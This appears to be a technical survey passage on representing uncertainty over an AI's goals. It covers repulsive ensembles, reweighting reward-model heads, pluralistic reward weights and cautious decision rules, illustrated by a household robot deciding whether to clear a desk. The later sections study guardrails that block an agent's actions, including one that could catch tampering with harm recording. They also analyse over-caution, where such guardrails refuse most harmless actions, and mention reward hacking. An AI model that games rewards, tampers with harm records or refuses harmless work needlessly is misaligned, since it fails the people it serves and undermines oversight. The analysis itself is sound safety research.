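$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(\theta_j \mid D) + \nabla_{\theta_j}\kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big].$$

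D'Angelo and Fortuin drop the averaging because closeness in parameter space can mislead when the posterior has several peaks. They also give a version whose kernel compares the members' predictions instead of their parameters.

### Why the strength has to be one

One can multiply the repulsive term by a strength $\beta$ and ask where the members would settle. The gradients now cancel when $\beta \log \rho$ and $\log p(\theta \mid D)$ differ by a constant, which means that

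$$\rho(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid D)^{1/\beta}.$$

If two hypotheses correspond to separate peaks of the same shape, with posterior odds of 19 to 1, the ensemble's odds become $19^{1/\beta}$, which matches the posterior only at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 2$ the odds are 4.4 to 1, so the robot would give a weight of 0.19, rather than 0.05, to the hypothesis that the papers matter. At $\beta = 10$ the weight is 0.43. With weaker repulsion, at $\beta = 1/2$, the odds rise to 361 to 1.

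The constant in front of a diversity objective has no such correct value. In DivDis, $\lambda_1$ sets how much accuracy on the source data the heads may give up for independence, and users choose it based on how well the heads turn out. It also doesn't depend on the amount of data, and a constant penalty added to an average loss is as strong with a million examples as with a hundred. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, instead divide the repulsion term in a repulsive ensemble's loss by the number of training examples. Ten times as much data then makes the repulsion ten times weaker relative to the average loss, so evidence can outweigh it.

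In a repulsive ensemble, the number of members near a hypothesis represents its posterior weight. In the desk example, twenty members would ideally split 19 to 1. The update doesn't force members apart once they are well outside each other's range, and it lets most of them share a hypothesis as long as they don't coincide exactly.

Practitioners don't always use the derived strength. Haußmann and colleagues say that $\beta$ should be 1 in the idealised derivation, but that one can tune it in practice to control training and the degree of diversity. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles to predict how probable certain particle collisions are, varying the strength from 0 to 10 and the training set from about 1% to 80% of 1.1 million simulated events. The strength affected the estimated uncertainties only when they trained on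 less than about a tenth of the events.

That is reassuring for problems where more data narrow down the answer. If the data favour one hypothesis by a factor of $e^{1000}$, a strength of 10 still leaves a factor of $e^{100}$. It is less reassuring when two hypotheses fit equally well, because the 19 to 1 odds between them then come from the prior and the parameter settings and need not grow with the data. At $\beta = 2$ those odds shrink to 4.4 to 1, however many examples there are.

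### How repulsive ensembles perform

The clearest successes are on problems small enough for a trustworthy comparison. D'Angelo and Fortuin used 50 small networks to fit a curve to 90 points in two clusters with a gap between them. They compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. An ordinary ensemble was overconfident in the gap, and so were ensembles whose members repelled each other's parameters. When the members repelled each other's predictions instead, the ensemble's uncertainty closely matched the reference. In a second test, with five clusters of points arranged in a ring, the ensembles with repelling predictions were confident near the data and uncertain far from it, while most of the other ensembles were overconfident there.

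On images, the gains were small and mixed. With 50 networks trained on pictures of clothing, accuracy was 91.1% for an ordinary ensemble and 91.3% for the best repulsive one. A score for telling clothing from handwritten digits, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.958 to 0.971 when predictions repelled each other. The average gap between confidence and accuracy widened slightly, from 0.012 to about 0.015. With 20 larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, repelling predictions narrowed that gap from 0.049 to between 0.044 and 0.047. But accuracy fell from 85.6% to about 84.8%, and the score for recognising unfamiliar images fell from 0.843 to about 0.79.

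None of these tests checks the most important property here, whether the members divide between two hypotheses in the right proportion. That would require a target with at least two separate peaks of known weight. D'Angelo and Fortuin tested their updates on two artificial distributions, but each had a single peak. Good uncertainty in a gap between data points shows that the members spread out sensibly around the curves that fit, but not that 19 of 20 members would end up on a hypothesis with a weight of 0.95.

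Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, come closer to the subject of goals. They train an agent from a fixed record of past behaviour and use a small ensemble to estimate the long-run reward of each action. The members repel each other on actions the agent might take but the record doesn't cover, and the agent acts on a deliberately low estimate. Yu and colleagues argue that the repulsion helps recover the true posterior. But the record contains the rewards, so this posterior captures uncertainty about how much reward an action will earn, not about which reward function is right.

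### How many members a small weight needs

An ensemble of $K$ members that stores weights by counting members can't represent a weight between 0 and $1/K$. With two members, the only possible weights for two hypotheses are 1 and 0 or one half each, so the ensemble can't represent 0.95 and 0.05. Twenty members could, but if they were independent draws from the posterior, there would be a 36% chance that none landed on the hypothesis with weight 0.05. That chance would be 60% for ten members and 77% for five, and a 95% chance of at least one hit would require 59 members. Repulsive members aren't independent draws, so these figures are only a guide, but ensembles are usually small. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) reports that five to ten members are typical and that many peaks of the posterior therefore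 remain unexplored.

Faithful sampling can miss an unlikely hypothesis, which is awkward for the Bayesian. About 90% of the time, two faithful draws for the household robot would both be the hypothesis that the owner wants a clear desk, leaving the robot no record of the possibility that the papers matter. Two heads forced to disagree would preserve that possibility, but with ten times its proper weight. If a person will review the list of hypotheses before the robot acts, the ensemble forced to disagree is better.

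Steger and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Since the guarantee requires infinitely many members, they argue that repulsion in a small ensemble should steer members towards peaks whose predictions differ. They apply it to unlabelled images from a different data set, or to training images with their patches shuffled, because forcing members apart on the training data can make them fit worse and makes the ensemble uncertain where independent networks would be confident. They also replace the separate networks with heads on a shared one. The result resembles DivDis, although it was developed from a method for approximating the posterior. With so few members, covering the possibilities takes priority over representing their proportions.

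Adding members to the ensemble wouldn't help with a hypothesis that the network can't express. Bahl and colleagues found that every member of an ensemble of very small networks overestimated the same large values. Averaging the members didn't remove the error, but using larger networks reduced it by up to a factor of a hundred.

### Hypotheses with a gap between them

The second limit would remain even with a large ensemble. The update uses only the gradient of the log posterior (the score), which contains very little information about the relative probability of different peaks. If a peak has the shape $g(\theta)$ and a weight of 0.05, the log density near it is $\log 0.05 + \log g(\theta)$. Taking the gradient removes the constant $\log 0.05$, so a member near that peak moves exactly as it would if the weight were 0.95.

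Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, work this out for two bell curves of width $\sigma$ centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, with weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The score at a point $x$ is

$$-\frac{x}{\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\pi_1 - \pi_2\, e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}}{\pi_1 + \pi_2\, e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the exponential at $x = -3$ is about $10^{-13}$, so the last fraction is almost exactly 1 whether $\pi_1$ is 0.95 or 0.05. The weights make a visible difference only near $x = 0$, where there is hardly any probability.

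They prove that SVGD gets stuck as a result. If the members are distributed correctly within each peak but in the wrong proportions between peaks, the update shrinks towards zero as the peaks move apart. In their simulations, the final split depended heavily on where the members started, and starting them from a wide spread did not fix this. The proof covers SVGD, but the same reasoning applies to the update of D'Angelo and Fortuin. That update is the difference between the posterior's score and the ensemble's, and near each peak the two scores are equal even if the ensemble has 10 members there and should have 19.

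This doesn't contradict the guarantee for infinitely many members. Some of those would lie in the gap, where the scores do differ, and probability would leak across until the proportions were right. But the time this takes grows roughly exponentially with the depth of the gap, measured as a difference in log density, and an ensemble of 20 is unlikely to have any members there at the start. More training examples deepen the gap. If every route between two solutions passes through settings whose average loss is 0.01 nats higher, then with 10,000 examples the posterior density there is lower by a factor of $e^{100}$. Multiplying by $n$ turns small loss differences into informative odds, but it also isolates the hypotheses from each other.

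How much harm this does depends on what the peaks are. Many peaks in a neural network's posterior are copies of one function with the hidden units in a different order, and Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that ignoring these copies doesn't change the predictions. It does harm when the peaks are different hypotheses, such as "go by the animal" and "go by the background". The number of members on each peak then depends mostly on how often training from a random start leads to that peak, as with the independently trained networks on Waterbirds-CC, and derived repulsion doesn't guarantee a better count.

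This insensitivity also occurs outside ensembles. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching, which fits a model to data by comparing scores, as "completely blind" to the relative mass of disconnected components. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) reports the same problem with count data, where a related method recovered the right mixture only when the two components overlapped. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, at a fixed noise level, the training signal for the mixing weight vanishes as the components separate. Using more derivatives doesn't solve the problem, according to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026).

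Noise can help by moving members across the gap or filling it in. Wenliang and Kanagawa combined SVGD with random jumps that shrank over time and got closer to the true proportions, though they still call finding these proportions "challenging for all algorithms tested". Diffusion models, which learn the scores of data with varying amounts of noise added, may do better, because at high noise the components overlap and the score depends on their weights almost everywhere. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that they recover the weights. However, they learn from samples of the target distribution, and such samples are missing for a posterior over networks.

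As a simpler workaround for data that fall into separate clusters, *Learning deep kernels* suggests fitting a model to each cluster and weighting it by the number of data points in that cluster. Rival hypotheses don't divide the data this way, because every training example bears on all of them. Each hypothesis would need a separately calculated weight, regardless of how many ensemble members reached it.

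## Putting weights back on an ensemble

An engineer can train a varied ensemble first and set its weights afterwards, by testing each member on a few new examples and giving more weight to those that do well. Two of the three researchers behind DivDis later used this approach in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). DivDis uses new labels to pick a single head, while the later method keeps every head and uses the labels to adjust the weights.

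### From mistakes to weights

Their method, HyRe (for "Hypothesis Reweighting"), gives each of $K$ heads a starting weight of $1/K$. A user then labels a few examples from the situation in which the system will be used. If $L_k$ is the total loss of head $k$ on these examples, its new weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-L_j}},$$

and the ensemble's prediction is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. For classification, HyRe uses the 0-1 loss, which simply counts mistakes. Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The network itself needs no retraining.

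With cross-entropy as the loss, $e^{-L_k}$ would be the likelihood, and the formula would be Bayes' rule with equal priors. Generalised Bayesian inference keeps the formula but allows any loss. Lee, Williams and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that this is the only coherent way to update beliefs from a loss, given a few basic axioms. One axiom is that an uninformative loss leaves beliefs unchanged.

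The theorem takes the loss as given, though, so it doesn't determine the loss's scale. Doubling the loss squares the odds that each label contributes, and the theorem applies equally to the new weights. With two possible labels, HyRe's weights match those from ordinary Bayes' rule under the assumption that the right head agrees with 73% of the labels, because 0.73/0.27 is about $e$. Dividing the loss by a constant called the temperature changes that percentage. At a temperature of 0.1, the assumption is that the right head disagrees with one label in 22,000, and at a temperature of 5, with 45 in 100.

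Lee, Williams and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 10 on reward models and kept the default of 1, which was the most accurate with five or more labels. With twenty labels, accuracy was 93.7% at a temperature of 1 and about 92.9% at both extremes. But a single mistake changes the odds between two heads by a factor of 1.1 at a temperature of 10 and $e^{100}$ at 0.01. Because such different weights give accuracies within a point of each other, accuracy is a poor guide to the right temperature.

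Counting mistakes (the 0-1 loss) also worked better than using the likelihood (cross-entropy). On prompts that a chatbot should decline to answer, equal weights gave 58.6% accuracy. Ten labels raised this to 71.3% with the 0-1 loss but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy. With one label, cross-entropy was slightly ahead, at 62.5% against 60.8%, but further labels didn't help it. According to the HyRe paper, this is because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a head gives the labeled answer a probability of 0.001, that one example cuts the head's weight by a factor of 1,000, even if the label is a mistake. The 0-1 loss never cuts it by more than a factor of 2.7 per example.

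This need not be a serious problem for a Bayesian. It suggests that the heads' predicted probabilities are a bad model of how labels arise, which is again the problem of a misspecified likelihood. A likelihood that allows for some wrong labels also limits how much any one of them can distort the weights.

### Results on reward models

RewardBench is a collection of test sets for reward models. Each set contains prompts with pairs of answers, and a reward model is right about a pair if it gives the better answer the higher reward. Lee, Williams and colleagues attached 100 heads to existing reward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, trained the heads on general preference data and then reweighted them separately for each test set.

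| Overall accuracy on RewardBench (%) | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, one label per test set | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, five labels | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, ten labels | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Oracle: best weights, found with the test answers | 93.1 | 97.2 |

For the smaller model, adding heads with equal weights reduced performance, and reweighting them with one label reduced it further. With five labels, the ensemble only matched the original model, and with ten it did modestly better. The oracle row is an upper bound because it uses the test answers, but it suggests that the heads contained useful alternatives that ten labels were not enough to identify.

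Reweighting can also move an ensemble between conflicting goals, but only as far as mixing its existing heads allows. With equal weights, another ensemble agreed with 66.3% of human judgements about which answer was more helpful and 50.9% of judgements about which was more harmless. After reweighting with harmlessness labels, these figures were 64.2% and 57.7%. Retraining the model on harmlessness data raised agreement on harmlessness to 73.3% but lowered agreement on helpfulness to 32.1%.

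HyRe did not improve on equal weights for four data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring changes between training and use. The four cover online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and no score moved by more than 0.1 points. On a fifth, the tumor images from an unfamiliar hospital, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.2%, although results varied by several points between runs. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the lack of improvement. The heads may have been unable to express the right predictor, in which case different heads would be needed. Some of the shifts may also leave the task no more ambiguous than it was in training, so the heads would disagree little and reweighting them would have little effect.

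### What the equal start throws away

The robot with two heads forced to disagree can use the same update. Suppose the owner sees a photograph of another messy desk and says to clear it. Only hypothesis 2 gets this wrong, so the weights go from one half each to 0.73 for hypothesis 1 and 0.27 for hypothesis 2. A second label like this moves them to 0.88 and 0.12, and a third to 0.95 and 0.05.

So the robot needs three informative labels to reach the weights that the posterior gave it without any labels. After the first label, it would still leave the desk alone, because 0.73 is just short of the 0.75 at which clearing breaks even. A label for a desk covered in junk mail wouldn't help if clearing it is right under both hypotheses. Until the first label arrives, the robot acts on uniform weights.

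Starting with equal weights matters even more when a label favors the wrong hypothesis. If the owner says to leave the other desk alone, the weight on hypothesis 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the weights started at the posterior, it would fall from 0.95 to 0.87.

Generalised Bayesian inference doesn't require equal prior weights. The full update multiplies $e^{-L_k}$ by head $k$'s prior weight, which HyRe sets to $1/K$ for every head. An engineer who had trustworthy posterior weights from training could use those instead.

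How much information is lost by starting with equal weights also depends on why the heads differ. HyRe's heads differ because of random prior networks, not a penalty for agreement. Each head's output is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed network with random parameters. Training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the data, so the heads mostly agree on the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the trainable part no longer reliably cancels the random one, so the heads disagree more.

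Nothing pushes these heads onto separate hypotheses, so the number that settle on each one still roughly indicates its weight. The same is true of independently trained networks, but not of DivDis heads. Lee, Williams and colleagues chose random priors for a different reason. In their early experiments, explicit repulsion could overpower the training labels and produce heads that were diverse but inaccurate.

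### Other ways to weight reward models

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) train a chatbot with a pool of reward models, picking one to judge each pair of answers. An earlier method, LASER, started by treating all the reward models as equally good, so it used poor ones while it gathered evidence. To address this, Wu and Lu first run every reward model on existing human comparisons and record where it picks the answer that people preferred. From these records they learn a prior for each model's strengths on different kinds of prompt. During training, they draw a random score for each reward model from its current posterior, use the model with the highest score, and update the posterior using the resulting reward.

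They report better results than single reward models, ordinary ensembles and LASER. Old labels can evidently provide some of the information that HyRe gets from new ones. But this works only where the candidate reward models disagree on the old comparisons, because two models that agree on all of them would start with the same record.

Another approach changes the weights from one input to the next. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, work on models that estimate, partway through a solution, the chance that it will end in a correct answer. Their heads also have random priors and equal starting weights. On held-out problems, they let a language model continue each partial solution several times and count the successes. If $S$ of $N$ attempts succeed and head $m$ predicted a success rate of $r_m$, its likelihood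 is proportional to

$$r_m^{S}(1-r_m)^{N-S}.$$

A small network learns to predict the resulting weights, so that it can supply them for new problems where nobody has counted successes.

A second step multiplies each weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, which favours heads with low predictions. This corrects for a known bias in the heads, which overestimate the chances of the language model in use because their training labels often come from a stronger one. Qiao and colleagues describe the step as another Bayesian update, but a low prediction isn't an observation. In the desk example, the same step would raise the weight of hypothesis 2 whenever the robot considered clearing the desk, even though the robot had learned nothing new about the owner.

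Compared with a standard model, the combined method reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 0.257 to 0.186 on four benchmarks. When Qiao and colleagues removed either step on one benchmark, calibration got worse. These results are more direct evidence about calibration than HyRe's accuracy scores, but they concern the weighted prediction. A calibrated average doesn't establish that each head has the right weight, because different predictions and weights can produce the same average. For example, two heads that predict 0.4 and 0.8 average to 0.6 with equal weights, and so do heads that predict 0.5 and 0.9 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

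Giving more weight to the model that appears best can also do harm. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) combines several reward models for image editing and weights them by quality scores from GPT-4. The choice of weights changed the results considerably, but the paper warns that such simple weighting schemes may worsen reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score well without being good.

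One can also learn a distribution over reward parameters directly instead of training an ensemble and weighting it. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), such a distribution predicted held-out preferences better than a five-member ensemble, even when both used only five sets of parameters.

### Weights that measure something else

Some recent methods attach weights to reward functions that add up to one but aren't probabilities of being right. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give the clearest example in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They want an ensemble to reflect the fact that people disagree. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p^*$ be the fraction of annotators who prefer $y_1$. The ensemble's corresponding share is

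$$\hat{p} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)],$$

the total weight $\alpha_j$ of the reward functions that rank $y_1$ higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average of $(\hat{p}-p^*)^2$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

They prove that a number of reward functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. To build the ensemble, they train one reward model to match the annotators' vote shares, then repeatedly train another on the remaining error and refit all the weights. On four data sets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one answer could. The gains tapered off at around six models.

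In such an ensemble, a weight of 0.95 means that the reward functions represent the views of about 95% of the annotators on some question. It can be used as the probability that a particular owner wants a clear desk only if that owner is a random member of the same population, and even then only as a prior. Once the owner has answered, that probability should move close to 0 or 1, while the share of people who like clear desks doesn't change.

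The difference is clearest when the training data don't determine the goal. Suppose every annotator agrees on every training comparison, and both candidate reward functions rank all those answers correctly. Then $\hat{p}$ equals $p^*$ whatever the weights are, so pairwise calibration can't distinguish a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.95.

Halpern and colleagues point out that disagreement in the data doesn't fully determine the weights either. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C. Half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or all six possible rankings might be equally common. The weight on the ranking A, B, C is one half in the first case and one sixth in the second, but both cases produce the same pairwise shares, so more comparisons of the same kind would never show which is right.

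Weights can also describe the mixed tastes of a single person. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards. They learn starting weights from many users so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt them to a new user. These are a better starting point than equal weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, make the weights positive and sum to one, like probabilities, but the weights express the relative importance of styles such as conciseness and formality. The method represents uncertainty about the user separately, and this uncertainty shrinks as examples accumulate.

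For a single decision, the two readings can lead to the same arithmetic. Weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give clearing the desk a value of 8 whether they are probabilities or the importance the owner attaches to tidiness and to the papers. But if they are probabilities, asking the owner could reveal that the papers matter and prevent a loss of 30, whereas asking would add no information if the weights already describe the owner's tastes correctly.

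*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) shows one way to separate disagreement from uncertainty. Its reward model describes each comparison with a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, using one parameter for the expected preference and another for the amount of evidence. The second parameter distinguishes a well-established even split from a preference that is still unknown, since both can have an expected preference of 0.5.

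## Decision rules that need few or no weights

When hypothesis weights are unreliable, a system can use a decision rule that doesn't need them. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, scores each action by its lowest value under any hypothesis and picks the action with the highest score. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret under any hypothesis is smallest. An action's regret under a hypothesis is the difference between its value and the value of the best available action under that hypothesis.

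| Action | Lowest value | Regret if the owner wants the desk cleared | Regret if the papers matter | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the desk | −30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under both rules the robot leaves the desk alone, and it would do so whether hypothesis 2 had a weight of one half, 0.05 or one in a million. (If the robot may act at random, clearing the desk a quarter of the time brings the largest expected regret down to 7.5.)

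The worst-case rule and minimax regret can lead to different actions when the stakes change. Suppose clearing the desk when the papers matter meant a loss of only 5. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would still leave the desk alone, because −5 is less than 0. Under minimax regret, it would clear the desk, because a regret of 5 is smaller than a regret of 10. If there are two actions and two hypotheses and the robot cannot randomise, minimax regret always picks the same action as an average with weights of one half, so it behaves as if the uniform weights were correct.

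### Why a guarantee needs only coverage

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, argue for caution by imagining a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote misses a danger whenever the right member is in the minority. Using the committee's highest estimate of harm avoids this problem, because that estimate is at least as high as the right member's.

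This argument suits an ensemble forced to disagree because it requires the truth to be on the list but doesn't use probabilities. The worst-case rule also protects against bad weights. If a robot states a probability of 0.95 that should have been 0.6, acting on its weights will lead it to clear away important papers in 40 homes out of 100, while following the worst-case rule will lead it to clear away none. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that people can't safely accept confidently wrong predictions of harm from a superintelligent system.

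But the same rule refuses more often as the ensemble grows. Adding a hypothesis can lower an action's worst-case value but never raise it, while the value of doing nothing usually stays near zero under every hypothesis. If each member wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, independently of the others, 20 members block 33% of harmless actions and 100 members block 87%. Members trained to disagree could block even more. If their false alarms never overlap, 50 members are enough to block every harmless action.

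This worry has some experimental support. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) mentions experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which planning for the worst possible return hurt more than it helped.

Adding hypotheses does not push minimax regret towards refusal in the same way, because a new hypothesis can also raise the regret of doing nothing. Suppose a third hypothesis is that guests are about to arrive and a clear desk is worth 40. Doing nothing now has a possible regret of 40, so the robot clears the desk, however unlikely the guests are. The rule's choice therefore depends heavily on whichever hypothesis has the highest stakes. Those stakes are often arbitrary, since multiplying a reward function by four makes every regret four times as large without changing the best behaviour.

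### Cut-offs

The obvious fix is to drop far-fetched hypotheses before looking for the worst case, but that requires a measure of how far-fetched each one is, and the natural measure is its posterior weight. The hypothesis that the papers matter has a weight of 5%, so the robot keeps it and leaves the desk alone if the cut-off is 1%, but drops it and clears the desk if the cut-off is 10%.

A cut-off needs less accurate weights than an average does, because the robot only has to know whether each hypothesis's weight is above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1%, mistaking a weight of 2% for 8% makes no difference. But two heads forced to disagree don't provide even this information, because uniform weights put both hypotheses at 50%, and any cut-off below that keeps them both.

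### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter turn the cut-off into a full design for a reinforcement learner. Their agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. Uncertainty about the goal thus appears as uncertainty about what will earn reward. The agent updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, then takes the most probable models in order until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the resulting set and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$, the agent follows

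$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

The weights determine only which models enter the set. At $\beta = 0.9$, the set contains only the hypothesis that the owner wants a clear desk, so the robot clears the desk. At $\beta = 0.99$, the set contains both hypotheses, and the robot leaves the desk alone.

A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it can also let a mentor choose an action. It uses the weights again to estimate how well the mentor would do, by drawing a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

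Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that detecting it is within the computing limits assumed for the world-models. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$ and $c_E$ is a positive constant.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the truth until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at their prior value, $c_E$. The chance that the true model's weight ever drops to a tenth of its prior value is at most one in ten, so the zero-reward model probably keeps some weight too, and a high enough $\beta$ keeps it in the set. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case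 value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or defers to the mentor.

No one has to tell the agent that $E$ is bad, or even describe $E$ to it. But the agent also avoids unprecedented events that people would welcome.

The result depends more heavily on prior weights than the term "worst case" suggests. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the gloomy model. If that weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter reply that letting the mentor choose actions for a period could raise the weight on the true model before the agent takes over. That helps with $w(\mu)$ but can't change $c_E$, because no data can distinguish the two models until $E$ happens. The proof also requires the true environment to be on the list, and Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only for very simple lists.

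### The Bayesian oracle

Bengio and colleagues separate judging risk from choosing actions. An agent proposes an action, and a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if that estimate is too high. Each hypothesis (they call it a theory) gives its own probability of harm, and they look for an estimate at least as high as the true theory's.

Their first result covers data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it predicts and uses the theory with the largest product. Once there are enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's. This is because the true theory then has the largest weight, so a rival can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher harm probability.

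This rule needs actual weights. Suppose that clearing the desk has a 10% chance of harm under hypothesis 1 and a 100% chance under hypothesis 2. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the products of weight and harm probability are 0.095 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses hypothesis 1 and estimates the risk at 10%. With weights of 0.5 each, the products are 0.05 and 0.5, so it uses hypothesis 2 and estimates the risk at 100%. We can't tell from the theorem which estimate is safe here, because its bound is guaranteed only after an unspecified amount of data.

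The second result drops the assumption of independent draws and works more like a cut-off. The guardrail sorts the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, and it uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P$ is the prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is never below the true theory's harm probability, at any time or for any proposed action. The proof again rests on the fact that the true theory's weight seldom falls far below its prior value. At the desk, $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps the hypothesis that the papers matter and $\alpha = 0.1$ drops it.

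Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. The second also requires the user to have some idea of how large that weight is, because otherwise they can't tell whether $\alpha$ is small enough.

A small $\alpha$ is most useful where data can't distinguish between theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm has occurred with one that predicts when harm will be recorded. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so their odds stay at the prior odds. A guardrail that keeps both can block the first attempt to tamper with the recording, if tampering is harmful under the true theory. This requires each theory to have enough weight to clear the cut-off, but it doesn't require knowing which has more.

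Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small game with ten possible actions. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weight. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. For a 95% guarantee in this game, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005.

When $\alpha$ was close to zero, where the guarantee applies, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to one, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the harm probabilities with the posterior weights, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. Bengio and colleagues list controlling excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

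The programme's approach has since changed. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio describes a predictor trained on an objective whose global minimum is the Bayesian predictor. The host, Robert Wiblin, says Bengio also believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. Ordinary training may not reach the global minimum, so the objective alone doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis weights are right.

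### Would an ordinary ensemble do as well?

Alignment researchers discussing Bengio's approach online disagreed about whether a posterior would add anything to an ordinary ensemble. The sceptics argued that training a network from a random start roughly amounts to drawing one sample from the posterior, so an ensemble of $N$ networks already includes most hypotheses with a weight well above $1/N$. On this view, a full posterior adds only the less probable ones.

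They also doubted that a system could heed every improbable warning and still be useful. One hypothesis that fits human judgements of harm is "predict harm whenever a person wouldn't understand what is going on", and it is unlikely to have a tiny weight. A guardrail that stops for every improbable warning would therefore stop whenever the system did something that people couldn't follow, which includes much of what they might want a very capable system to do.

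Defenders answered that a usable posterior would let people choose how probable a warning must be before it counts, and set a stricter standard where the stakes are higher. The sceptics replied that people can already adjust the threshold on an ordinary classifier or ensemble. They argued that this should work on familiar inputs, and that Bayesian methods have no general guarantee on unfamiliar ones either.

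The sceptics' premise is weakened by the fact that independently trained networks are only rough samples from the posterior. Even with perfect samples, if 20 independent draws all predict no harm, the weight on harmful hypotheses could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 such draws. A posterior would therefore help most with severe harms whose probability is around 1% or less, provided that its small weights were accurate. The sceptics' argument also doesn't support an ensemble forced to disagree, because its members aren't even rough samples from the posterior.

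### Scoring by the most pessimistic reward model

In the largest direct comparison among these sources, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) scored language-model answers with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the average score, the median, the lowest score and the average minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement.

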